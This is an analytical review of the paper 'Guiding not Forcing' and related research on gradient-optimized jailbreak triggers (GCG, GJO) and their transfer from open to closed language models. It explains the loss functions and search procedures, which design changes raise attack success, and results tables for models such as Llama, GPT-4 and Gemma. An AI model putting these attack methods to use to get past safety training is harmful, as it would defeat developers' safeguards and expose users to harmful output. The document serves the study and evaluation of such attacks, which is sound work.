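# "Guiding not Forcing": unnecessary constraints and the transfer of optimization jailbreaks between language models

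## What is an optimization jailbreak, and why does it matter whether it transfers?

Companies that offer chatbots train them to refuse some requests. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) by computing how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next. After its first training, on web text, a model will continue nearly any prompt, including harmful ones. Developers therefore add safety training, in which they show the model examples of refusals, or collect ratings of its answers and adjust it towards the ones that score well. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give a harmful answer that its developers trained it not to give.

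People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. In an optimization jailbreak, a search algorithm adds a string of tokens, called a trigger, to the request and changes it step by step until the model complies. The finished trigger usually looks like gibberish. It sometimes works on models that weren't used in the search, but often doesn't. In *Guiding not Forcing* (ACL 2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that triggers transfer poorly because the search requires the model to give an exact reply, and that loosening this requirement makes triggers work better on both the model used in the search and other models.

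Anyone can download an open model such as Meta's Llama and compute its gradients, the numbers that describe how a small change in the input would change a chosen score. Researchers call this white-box access. A closed model such as GPT-4 stays on its owner's servers, and outsiders see only its output, which is called black-box access. Searches for optimization jailbreaks need gradients, so attackers run them on open models.

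### How the search works

The word "trigger" goes back to 2019, when *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues) used gradients to find short token sequences that push a model to a chosen prediction whatever text they accompany. On pairs of sentences in which one follows from the other, these triggers cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Automatic searches mostly failed against chat models with safety training until July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

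Suppose, to keep the example harmless, that a developer has trained a model to refuse all questions about origami, and someone asks it how to fold a paper crane. GCG places a row of filler tokens after the question. It also fixes in advance the words with which the reply should begin, for instance "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane". These words are the prescribed opening. The search then looks for the trigger that makes this opening as probable as possible, which means minimizing the following loss:

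L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | q, x, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 1 to k

Here q is the request, x is the trigger, and a₁ to aₖ are the k tokens of the prescribed opening. The term p(aᵢ | q, x, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token of the opening, given the request, the trigger and the earlier tokens of the opening. The sum equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole opening. A loss of zero would mean the model is certain to begin with exactly these words.

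If an opening has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 1.05 (with natural logarithms). If the probability of one token drops to 0.001, the loss rises to about 7.9. One very unlikely token can therefore outweigh all the others, and the formula treats a token that determines whether the model complies the same as one that only affects punctuation.

Tokens are discrete, so the search cannot adjust a trigger smoothly and has to swap one token for another. With twenty positions and a vocabulary of tens of thousands, there are far too many swaps to try them all, so GCG uses the gradient to make a shortlist. For each position, it estimates how much every possible replacement would lower the loss, and in the 2023 experiments it kept the 256 most promising. It then drew 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlist, ran the model on each to get the true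 loss, and adopted the best one. It repeated this process up to 500 times, each time starting from the updated trigger, which adds up to as many as 256,000 trial prompts for one trigger.

A trigger found this way may work for only one request. To find one that works for many, Zou and colleagues summed the losses over 25 requests, adding each new request once the trigger had succeeded on the earlier ones. They also summed the losses over several models, hoping that a trigger that works on all of them would work on others too.

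### Why an affirmative opening stands in for compliance

The loss measures whether the reply starts with a particular sentence of agreement, not whether the reply is harmful. The attack works only if a model that starts by agreeing goes on to comply.

Zou and colleagues considered a more direct goal, making the model reproduce one complete harmful answer, but decided against it for two reasons. Many different answers would serve, and the model may assign some of them a much higher probability than the one the researchers wrote. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a trigger for all requests. An affirmative opening solves the second problem but only reduces the first, since the researchers still write one specific sentence where the model might have produced another.

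The opening repeats the request to keep the search from succeeding by changing the subject. If the search aimed only at the word "Sure", a trigger that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would make that word very likely, but the model wouldn't answer the question about the paper crane.

Later research on safety training helps explain why a few words of agreement at the start of a reply are so effective. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training mainly changes the model's probabilities over the first few tokens, enough to start a refusal, and that the protection quickly fails if the reply starts differently. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) offers reasons for this. People tend to refuse at the beginning of what they say, so the training examples do too. Developers also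 penalize large departures from the original model to keep it useful, and because early tokens strongly influence everything after them, changing the start produces safe behaviour with little change to the model. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also traces the pattern to the way models generate text, with each token depending on those before it. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow.

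### Who needs transfer

The search runs on an open model, called the source model. A target model is any other model on which someone tries the finished trigger. Researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge labels the reply harmful. The judge is normally a classifier, often a language model. Source ASR is the rate on the source model, and transfer ASR is the rate on a target model.

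An attacker has no access to a closed model's gradients. If triggers transfer, the attacker can instead run the search on a downloaded model, where nobody is watching, and send only the finished prompt to the closed one. Transfer would also help evaluators. An outside researcher could probe a closed system with triggers from open ones, and a developer could cheaply test each new release against a stock of old triggers. A high transfer ASR shows that a model is vulnerable, but a low one doesn't show that it is safe, because the triggers may just have been bad. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark for attacks and defenses, that testing a defense only with triggers made for the undefended model gives a lower bound on what a worst-case attacker could achieve.

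### The claim of 2023

GCG worked very well against the models used to optimize its triggers. Zou and colleagues optimized one trigger on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and on 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had much more thorough safety training.

The transfer results drew more attention. The team optimized triggers on two sizes of Vicuna, and then on Vicuna together with two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They tested these triggers on five closed models with 388 requests. The figures are success rates in percent.

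| What the prompt contained | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and trigger from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Request and trigger from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Success with at least one of four triggers | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

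In the second row, the researchers asked the model to start its reply with those words. This had little effect without a trigger, so the triggers contributed to the jailbreaks.

The last row counts a request as broken if any of four triggers broke it, and the Vicuna row gives the better of two triggers, so neither is the rate to expect from one run of the search. For PaLM-2, the team also sampled eight replies per prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. Zou and colleagues suggest that the high rates on the GPT models may be partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The triggers barely raised the success rate on Claude 2.

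Over the 500 steps, transfer to the closed models rose for roughly the first half and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models levelled off at its lowest values. The triggers were overfitting to peculiarities of the source models, so past a certain point a lower loss went with a weaker attack on other models.

### The doubts of 2024

In April 2024, Meade, Patel and Reddy tested the claim on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They optimized three triggers on each of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco, and measured how much each trigger raised the success rate over the bare request. Some triggers carried over to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. Transfer was particularly poor to the six models, from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families, that developers had trained with preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and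 worse answers. The average gain was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B.

Optimizing triggers on better-protected models did not help them transfer. Triggers from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. This was partly because the search found only weak triggers for the 13B model. They raised the attack success rate on that model by just 4 percentage points on average, so they had little effect to transfer. Longer searches might have done better, but Meade and colleagues capped each one at 24 hours and argue that an average attacker could not afford even that much computing.

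Chao and colleagues published their benchmark in the same month, with 100 harmful requests and a stricter judge. They gave GCG the easier task of finding a separate trigger for each request, but its ASR was still only 3% on Llama-2-7B, against 80% on Vicuna-13B. When they tried the Vicuna triggers on closed models, the transfer ASR was 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4.

These results contradict the earlier ones less than one would expect from the papers' titles. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, and they do not deny that triggers with wide reach exist. They argue that most GCG runs fail to find one. They also report averages over three triggers, whereas the 2023 paper often reports the best of several. The GPT-4 figures come from versions of the model released months apart, and OpenAI may have patched the model in between.

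The studies also used different judges, which probably made the 2023 rates too high and the 2024 rates too low. According to Meade and colleagues, the 2023 team used string matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. When Chao and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 300 examples, string matching labeled 64.2% of the harmless replies as harmful. Llama Guard, the judge in the study of 13 models, missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. Those misses are a weaker explanation for the averages of zero. Each average is based on 75 replies (three triggers, 25 requests), and if even a tenth of those had been harmful, a judge that catches two in five should have flagged about three.

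Some later work is closer to the original claim. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a GCG trigger can work across requests and models even when the search used one model and one request. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, from October 2025, treats transfer as well established but says that nobody had rigorously analysed when and why it happens. Overall, it seems that GCG sometimes produces a trigger that works across many requests and models, and that its loss is a poor guide to which triggers will do so.

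### The puzzle

Yang and colleagues also found that transfer was unreliable. In their tests, GCG triggers did badly even on target models with much weaker safeguards than the source model. This is surprising, because one would expect a prompt that gets past a well-guarded model to get past a poorly guarded one. Yet some handwritten jailbreaks, which are made without gradients, do transfer between models.

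Their example is a handwritten template with a short suffix tuned by random search. In tests by Chao and colleagues, it succeeded on 89% of requests for Vicuna, 90% for Llama-2, 93% for GPT-3.5 and 78% for GPT-4. This is not pure transfer, because the attack adjusts the suffix on each target. But it needed only two or three queries on average for Vicuna and GPT-3.5, so the template and a suffix prepared in advance must have accounted for nearly all of its success on those models. Handwritten templates do not always transfer, however. The most popular one from a public collection succeeded on 90% of requests for Vicuna and 0% for the other three models.

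Still, prompts that work on many models evidently exist, and gradient search seldom finds them even though it can put any token in any position. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which requires wording that the model would not produce on its own and also scores tokens that come after the ones that determine whether the model complies.

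## Which demands does the paper call superfluous, and how does it remove them?

Of all possible triggers of a given length, those that get a harmful answer out of model A form a set, F_A, and those that work on model B form another, F_B. A trigger transfers if it is in both sets. A search on model A finds only the triggers in F_A that its loss favours. Yang and colleagues want a loss for which nearly all of these triggers are also in F_B, even though the search never uses model B.

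"Guiding not Forcing" claims that GCG's loss does the opposite, because requiring an exact opening shrinks the reachable set and moves it into a part of F_A that is peculiar to model A. Shrinking alone would not move it there, since a small set can sit entirely inside the overlap. The claim also depends on the premise that triggers that force one particular sentence differ more from model to model than triggers that merely produce compliance. The diagram of overlapping sets illustrates this premise but cannot prove it.

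The overlap also depends on the two models, whatever the loss. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same kind of safety training, tried about 3,200 jailbreak prompts from public collections on each, and recorded how often each prompt avoided a refusal. These rates correlated at 0.984 between two models built from the same pretraining run (the first, long training on web text). The correlation fell to 0.811 for separate runs on the same data and to 0.779 for runs on different data. The most effective prompts carried over better. The top tenth for one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another run on the same data. The prompts were not optimized triggers, and the models had at most a billion parameters, but the results suggest that the overlap is large yet incomplete even for near-identical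 models.

### The response pattern constraint

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about brewing tea, and a trigger has overcome the refusal. The model would now begin its answer with "To brew tea, first boil some water", but the prescribed opening is "Sure, here's how to brew tea". GCG therefore still assigns the trigger a high loss and keeps changing it, even though it already works.

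Yang and colleagues call this extra loss the response pattern constraint. They write a for the prescribed opening and aᵗ for the opening that the jailbroken model would really produce, and compare the losses on the two:

L(x) = −log p(a | q, x)

Lᵗ(x) = −log p(aᵗ | q, x)

L_rp(x) = L(x) − Lᵗ(x)

As before, q is the request and x the trigger. The difference is the logarithm of p(aᵗ | q, x) / p(a | q, x), the ratio of the natural opening's probability to the prescribed one's. If the model gives its own opening a probability of 40% and the prescribed one 0.4%, the ratio is 100 and L_rp is about 4.6. A search that tries to close this gap uses its steps to change how the response is phrased.

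Two months earlier, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) had already called the usual objective "overconstrained" in *AdvPrefix*. They noticed that Llama-3 usually starts its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When they changed "Sure, here" to "Here" in the prescribed openings and ran GCG again, the final loss was lower and the attack succeeded more often.

### The token tail constraint

Even an opening that suits the model may be longer than it needs to be. Yang and colleagues therefore split Lᵗ at some position s:

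Lᵗ(x) = L_safety(x) + L_tail(x)

L_safety(x) = −Σᵢ log p(aᵗᵢ | q, x, aᵗ₁, …, aᵗᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 1 to s

L_tail(x) = the same sum from i = s + 1 to k

The first part covers the tokens that decide whether the model complies. The second part, the token tail constraint, penalizes a trigger for later tokens that do not affect compliance.

This example uses invented probabilities to show how much the tail can matter. It splits an opening about tea into four pieces and treats each as one token. The model is more likely to write "make" than "brew", and it tends to leave a blank line before a list.

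| Token | Probability | Loss | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Here's" | 0.9 | 0.105 | 3% |
| "how to" | 0.8 | 0.223 | 6% |
| "brew tea:" | 0.3 | 1.204 | 31% |
| single line break | 0.1 | 2.303 | 60% |

The total loss is 3.84, and 91% of it comes from the last two tokens, which affect only wording and format. This distorts the search, because a swap that raises the probability of the line break from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.69, while a swap that makes the first two tokens certain lowers it by only 0.33. GCG would therefore choose the line-break swap.

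The split assumes that compliance depends on the first few tokens, and there is good evidence for this in older models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reports that Llama-2-7B, before any safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers forced its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Forcing safety-trained models to start with the first few tokens of a harmful answer raised their rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%.

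Newer models fit the assumption less well. Zhu and colleagues forced whole prescribed openings into the replies of four models, which brings the loss to zero by construction, and many answers were still incomplete or sarcastic. Under GCG, Gemma-2 rarely refused outright, but it usually began as prescribed and then failed to provide what was asked. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, where a trigger gave the prescribed opening a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B and the model then continued harmlessly. For such models, no small s separates the tokens that matter from the rest, and a trigger with a low loss may lie outside F_A.

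### How GJO loosens the objective

Guided Jailbreaking Optimization (GJO) keeps GCG's search procedure and makes two changes to what it optimizes. To remove the response pattern constraint, it adds an opening instruction after the request, a sentence that asks the model to start with the prescribed opening. In the tea example, the model no longer has to arrive at "Here's how to brew tea" unprompted, because the prompt contains these words. To remove the token tail constraint, GJO computes the loss on only the first two tokens of the opening. With g for the opening instruction, the new loss is:

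L_GJO(x) = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | x, q, g, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 1 to 2

The two changes depend on each other. GCG's long opening keeps the search from changing the subject, but a loss on two tokens does not. In GJO the opening instruction does this instead, since it spells out the rest of the sentence.

GJO also places the trigger before the request, whereas GCG places it after. Yang and colleagues compared the two positions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the trigger in front, scoring two tokens was enough to lower the loss on the whole opening, but with the trigger behind, the search had to score more, which brings back part of the tail. Both positions had similar success rates when the complete opening was scored, so the front position seems to help because the loss needs fewer tokens. They do not explain why position has this effect.

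### What the loss and the formats show

To check that the response pattern constraint was gone, Yang and colleagues first measured the loss of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on text it writes naturally. On the first ten tokens of its replies to harmless prompts, the loss was between 0.04 and 0.24. If these are averages per token, as is usual, they correspond to a typical token probability of 79% to 96%. During the GCG search, the loss on the prescribed opening stayed well above this range, even after the trigger had jailbroken the model. Under GJO, the loss was mostly within the range.

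The GCG half of this result is more informative because it shows that a model can comply while the prescribed opening remains unnatural for it, so a jailbreak does not require a very low loss. The GJO half is close to what one would expect of any model that follows instructions, because asking for a sentence in the prompt makes it much more likely. It confirms that the prescribed and natural openings now agree, but it is not evidence that this agreement makes triggers transfer.

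For the token tail, they looked at the probabilities of single tokens. Even when Llama-3 produced the opening as intended, it gave some of the tokens a probability below 90%. Models also had different habits of layout. Asked to continue with a single line break and a plain "Step 1", they preferred the following:

| Model | Before the first step | "Step 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Gemma | blank line | bold |
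| Llama-2 | single line break | plain |
| Yi-1.5-9B | blank line | plain |

This is the most direct support for the premise about how models differ. A trigger that scores well on the full opening has to suppress Llama-3's tendency to write bold headings, which is useless on Llama-2 because it lacks that tendency. It also implies that the tail should matter less when Llama-2 is the source model, since Llama-2 already tends to use the prescribed format.

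### Problems with the formulas

Lᵗ depends on the reply the jailbroken model would actually give, which may change with each new trigger. At the start of a search the model refuses, so there is no jailbroken reply to measure. L_rp is therefore the distance to a point that changes during the search, and a search cannot minimize Lᵗ by itself. If aᵗ meant whatever the model says, a confident refusal would also have a low Lᵗ.

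Ideally, according to Zhu and colleagues, the search would minimize −log Σ p(y | q, x), where the sum runs over the set Y of all replies that a judge would accept as harmful answers to the request. This loss falls whenever any harmful answer becomes more likely, however the model words it, and Y stays the same throughout the search. Computing the sum is infeasible because Y is so large, so AdvPrefix replaces the sum with one or a few openings chosen for each model, which must be likely from the outset and lead to complete answers. Geisler and colleagues instead account for how the model's replies change during the search. Their method samples replies under the current trigger, has a judge score them, and adjusts the trigger to raise the probability of the more harmful ones. GCG's objective is the special case in which the only sample is always the same prescribed opening and always receives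 the maximum score.

A second difficulty is that the two constraints overlap. If the natural reply has a blank line where the prescribed opening has a single line break, the formulas count that difference under L_rp, but Yang and colleagues discuss it under the token tail. It makes more sense to read the tail as a split of the loss on the prescribed opening into early and late tokens, which is also how GJO computes it.

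The opening instruction raises a larger problem because it adds a sentence to the prompt as well as deleting a term from the loss. GCG's loss is conditioned on the request and the trigger, while GJO's is also conditioned on the added sentence, which stays in the prompt when someone sends it to another model. The sentence may make both models easier to jailbreak, which would enlarge F_A, F_B and perhaps their overlap. The triggers might then transfer better even if the search were no better at finding shared ones. Adding the same instruction to finished GCG triggers would help separate the two effects. Still, for an attack that has to work on other models, the instruction has an advantage over AdvPrefix because it is sent with the prompt, whereas AdvPrefix chooses openings to suit how the source model tends to respond.

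### Overfitted or over-constrained?

GJO's looser loss also raises the success rate on the source model itself. This suggests that overfitting to the source model, a common explanation for poor transfer, is not GCG's only problem. If it were, loosening the loss should have lowered the success rate on that model somewhat. Triggers did seem to overfit late in the 2023 searches, though.

"Over-constrained" describes this better. Requiring an exact opening rules out many triggers that would work on the source model, including many that would also work on other models, so both kinds are harder to find. Some overfitting to requests may still be involved, since Yang and colleagues optimized each trigger on 20 requests and tested it on 200. A low ASR on the source model can therefore also mean that the trigger fits its training requests too closely.

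Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested a much wider range of attacks and found that stronger jailbreaks on a source model also tended to succeed on a target model. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, took ten replies to each, and used the average harmfulness score on one model to predict success on another. The prediction was reliably good when the two models represented ordinary prompts in similar ways. A further experiment suggests that this similarity is a cause of transfer, since attacks made on a source model worked better on the target after the source was trained to imitate the target's answers to harmless prompts. The jailbreak prompts came from 33 fixed strategies, so the study provides little evidence about GCG's loss in particular.

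### Other accounts of transfer

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, argue that transfer depends on what a model takes the request to be about. To measure each token's "perceived importance", they ask the model to complete a sentence about the prompt's intent, remove the prompt's tokens one at a time, and record how much each removal changes the completion. In their main example, a GCG trigger accounted for 63% of the perceived importance on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the source model, and drew attention away from the harmful words. On Llama-2-13B-Chat its share was 35%, and the model refused. Swapping the two halves of the trigger cut its share on the source model by 23 points. They conclude that triggers rely on interactions between tokens that are tied to the source model's parameters.

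The example covers only one request, and the swap is weak evidence because reversing the halves of an ordinary sentence would make it harder for any reader to understand. The paper's aggregate measure supports the first point. Across 520 requests, importance shifted about seven times as much between the source and target models for GCG as for the paper's own attack, which replaces harmless words in the request with synonyms. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) also reports that successful GCG triggers suppress the request's influence inside the model, though it studies transfer between requests rather than between models.

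Much of this complements the account of Yang and colleagues. Lin and colleagues also blame the pursuit of a predefined reply, and an over-constrained trigger could fail by losing importance on the target model. The two groups disagree about the remedy. Lin and colleagues want to avoid long added sequences, which they consider prone to overfitting. But GJO's 100-token triggers transfer better than GCG triggers of the same length, so length cannot be the main obstacle. In *Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead blame how the search uses gradients, because its update directions depend on the source model's own geometry. A search could have both this problem and a bad objective.

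*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (October 2025) defines the refusal direction as the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse, and removing it makes refusals rarer. The "suffix push" is how far a trigger moves the activations back along this direction. In results for 10,000 GCG triggers on each of four models, the push was, of the trigger properties, the best predictor of whether a trigger worked on requests other than its own. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and 37 on Llama 2, for otherwise average cases.

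The evidence is weaker between models. The push predicted transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but no factor was significant in the reverse direction, probably because so few triggers succeeded. Adding a reward for a larger push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 raised the ASR from 1.38% to 2.14%, but stronger rewards lowered it again. The push may be easier to use for identifying good triggers than as an optimization target.

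This account describes what a successful trigger does to a model, so it hardly competes with Yang and colleagues' account of which triggers a search can find. Since all 10,000 triggers per model came from GCG searches for a prescribed opening, the study could not show whether a looser objective finds triggers with a larger push. Measuring the push of GJO triggers, with and without the opening instruction, would connect the two accounts.

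## How much did transfer improve, and what caused the gain?

To compare GJO with GCG, Yang and colleagues took 20 training requests and 200 test requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests with a prescribed opening for each request and a classifier that serves as judge. The source models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each had seven targets: the other Llama, Gemma-7B, Qwen2-7B, Yi-1.5-9B, Vicuna-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team ran each search three times.

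The comparison was fair to GCG, which used triggers of the same length as GJO's and the same number of search steps. GCG's prescribed openings also suited each source model ("Here is" for Llama-3 and "Sure, here" for Llama-2), so the baseline already included part of the fix that Zhu and colleagues proposed.

GJO raised the average transfer ASR across the seven targets from 18.4% to 50.3% with Llama-3 as the source and from 20.5% to 49.9% with Llama-2. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation of the three runs, in percent.

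| Tested on | GCG, Llama-3 source | GJO, Llama-3 source | GCG, Llama-2 source | GJO, Llama-2 source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model itself | 31.5 ± 27.6 | 85.2 ± 0.3 | 50.8 ± 14.7 | 77.8 ± 1.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5 ± 15.6 | 87.5 ± 1.7 | 25.3 ± 7.1 | 81.8 ± 3.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 88.2 ± 1.0 | 18.7 ± 4.1 | 82.3 ± 3.6 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0 ± 7.0 | 58.8 ± 22.3 | 32.3 ± 13.1 | 67.0 ± 3.1 |
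| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 ± 17.9 | 72.2 ± 7.8 | 57.3 ± 19.7 | 80.2 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 ± 3.3 | 13.5 ± 4.9 | 6.7 ± 3.4 | 16.7 ± 2.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 10.7 ± 9.9 | 1.0 ± 0.9 | 15.8 ± 5.3 |
| The other Llama | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 21.0 ± 7.4 | 2.5 ± 0.0 | 5.2 ± 1.2 |

Qwen2, Vicuna, Yi and GPT-3.5, which have weaker safeguards, account for more than four fifths of the rise in each overall average. On these four targets, the mean ASR rose from about 30% with GCG to 77% with Llama-3 as the source, and from about 33% to 78% with Llama-2. On the three stronger targets, it rose from about 3% to 15% with Llama-3 and 13% with Llama-2. The triggers still fail on most requests to these models, and Yang and colleagues list strong targets as an unsolved problem.

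GJO was also more consistent on the source models. GCG's standard deviation on Llama-3 was almost as large as its mean, while GJO's three runs gave nearly the same result. GJO's results were not always consistent on the target models, however. Its triggers from Llama-3 had a standard deviation of 22 points on Yi, and on Gemma their standard deviation was about as large as the mean.

### Requests from other collections

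For the conference version, Yang and colleagues tested the Llama-3 triggers, without further optimization, on 320 requests from AIR-Bench 2024, which draws on regulations and policy documents, and 217 from WildAttack, which come from real attacks and online platforms. Over the seven target models, excluding the source model, GJO raised transfer ASR from 38.3% to 72.4% on AIR-Bench and from 8.1% to 46.1% on WildAttack. The paper's averages for these tests include the source model. It also mistakenly gives the GCG average for AIR-Bench as 32.3%, but the eight figures in that row average 38.3%.

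GJO's lead therefore does not depend on HarmBench's requests. The success rates are harder to interpret because they vary widely between datasets. Against Llama-2, GCG triggers worked on 2.2% of HarmBench requests but 24.9% of AIR-Bench requests, and GJO's rate on GPT-4 rose from 13.5% to 59.4%. The models may refuse fewer AIR-Bench requests even without triggers, but there are no figures for requests without triggers to check this. On WildAttack, GJO's rate on GPT-3.5 was only 10.9%, compared with 72.2% on HarmBench, and the paper does not explain the drop.

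### What each change contributed

Yang and colleagues also tested each of GJO's two main changes alone. In the table below, the rows for weaker and stronger targets show averages of their results over the two groups described above.

| Source model and test | GCG | Shorter loss only | Opening instruction only | Both (GJO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, on itself | 31.5 | 25.8 | 51.0 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3, four weaker targets | 30.0 | 22.6 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
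| Llama-3, three stronger targets | 2.8 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3, all seven targets | 18.4 | 14.1 | 44.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama-2, on itself | 50.8 | 20.7 | 81.7 | 77.8 |
| Llama-2, four weaker targets | 33.4 | 30.3 | 77.5 | 77.8 |
| Llama-2, three stronger targets | 3.4 | 3.1 | 10.8 | 12.6 |
| Llama-2, all seven targets | 20.5 | 18.6 | 49.3 | 49.9 |

The opening instruction alone produced 83% of the average gain in transfer with the Llama-3 source and 98% with the Llama-2 source. The shorter loss alone did not help, and on Llama-2 it cut the source ASR by more than half. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the response pattern constraint, which still obstructs the search. Another possible reason is that, without the instruction, a two-token loss lets the search succeed by changing the subject.

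With the instruction in place, shortening the loss mattered mainly for Llama-3 triggers on strong targets. This fits the token-tail explanation, since the prescribed layout suits Llama-2 but not Llama-3.

The evidence for this is weak because most of the gain on strong targets comes from one model, Llama-2, where the attack success rate rose from 4.7 ± 8.1 with the full loss to 21.0 ± 7.4. Three success rates that average 4.7% can only have a standard deviation of 8.1 if one is about 14% and the other two are about zero, so even the full loss sometimes produced a trigger that transferred. On GPT-4 and Gemma, the differences were small compared with the spread between runs.

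Yang and colleagues also kept the instruction and varied the number of tokens in the loss. Going from two tokens to the whole opening lowered the ASR of Llama-3 triggers from 21% to 2.5% on Llama-2 and from 85.2% to 71.8% on Llama-3 itself. On Qwen2 it stayed at about 87% throughout. The whole-opening condition seems to be the same as "opening instruction only" in the table, but the figures there are 4.7% for Llama-2 and 51.0% for Llama-3. The standard deviation on Llama-3 is 25 points, so a new set of three runs could easily differ this much, but Yang and colleagues do not say whether the runs were different. Shortening the loss therefore improved the ASR on Llama-3 by 13 or 34 points, depending on which whole-opening figure is used.

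### The missing control

Every prompt in these tables contains a trigger, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the opening instruction itself. In the 2023 tests by Zou and colleagues, asking for a reply that starts with "Sure, here's" had little effect without a trigger, but GJO's instruction asks for a longer opening, with both a full sentence that repeats the request and the beginning of a numbered list.

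With the instruction and a full loss, the three searches on Llama-3 produced triggers whose source ASR varied widely (51.0 ± 25.3). Yet the success of these same triggers varied little on Qwen2 (87.8 ± 2.1) and Vicuna (88.1 ± 3.1). If success on those two models depended on the trigger, the weaker triggers should have done worse. This evidence is indirect, but it seems more likely that the instruction accounted for most of the success there, or that nearly any trigger would have been enough alongside it.

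This can't be the whole explanation for strong targets. Llama-3 triggers optimized with the short loss did much better on Llama-2 than those optimized with the full loss, even though both were used with the same instruction. So in this case the search seems to have found better triggers.

*JPS* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which shares several researchers with GJO, used the same kind of instruction to attack models that read images as well as text. Its search makes small changes to an image's pixels instead of choosing tokens. With the instruction, the search converged after about 11 rounds of optimization instead of 16, and all three models began their replies as prescribed. Without it, none of the replies did. This confirms that the instruction makes the optimizer's task easier, but Chen and colleagues compared only losses and the openings of replies in this test, not success rates.

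They did run a version of the missing control by removing the optimized image and keeping the text. On HarmBench, the ASR fell from 93.5% to 18.5% on InternVL2 and from 89.5% to 42.5% on Qwen2-VL, but only from 98.0% to 96.5% on MiniGPT-4, which uses Vicuna as its language model. The text included a longer prompt that a group of AI agents had refined, so these figures don't measure the effect of an opening instruction alone. But they show that the optimized part of an attack can matter a lot on one model and very little on another.

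### Changing one ingredient at a time

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ran a cleaner set of comparisons on Gemma-3-12B with *TROPT*, an open-source toolkit for trigger searches. They started with a variant of GCG that looks for a 20-token trigger after the request, then changed one component at a time. For each version, they optimized 45 triggers, each on a single request, and had a judge score the replies to 100 other requests. The scores therefore measure how well a trigger generalizes to new requests on the same model, but don't directly measure transfer between models.

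Their controls show how much the surrounding text can matter. Twenty exclamation marks in place of a trigger scored 2% on their own and 72% inside a handwritten template. Replacing them with optimized triggers in that template added at most about 6 points. Yang and colleagues cite this template as an example of good transfer, but its success on Gemma-3 owes little to optimization, so it may not be a good example of what a gradient search should find.

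Other results support the idea of a response pattern constraint. Ben-Tov and Sharif recorded how a copy of Gemma-3 with its refusal mechanism disabled began its answers, and used these beginnings as the prescribed openings. The median score rose to more than 1.5 times that of the basic search. Since this version adds nothing to the prompt, the improvement must come from the search. GJO's ablation cannot establish this. In another version, they started the search from a handwritten text that asks for an affirmative reply, which more than doubled the median, although the results varied more between runs. This text resembles an opening instruction, except that the search can overwrite it.

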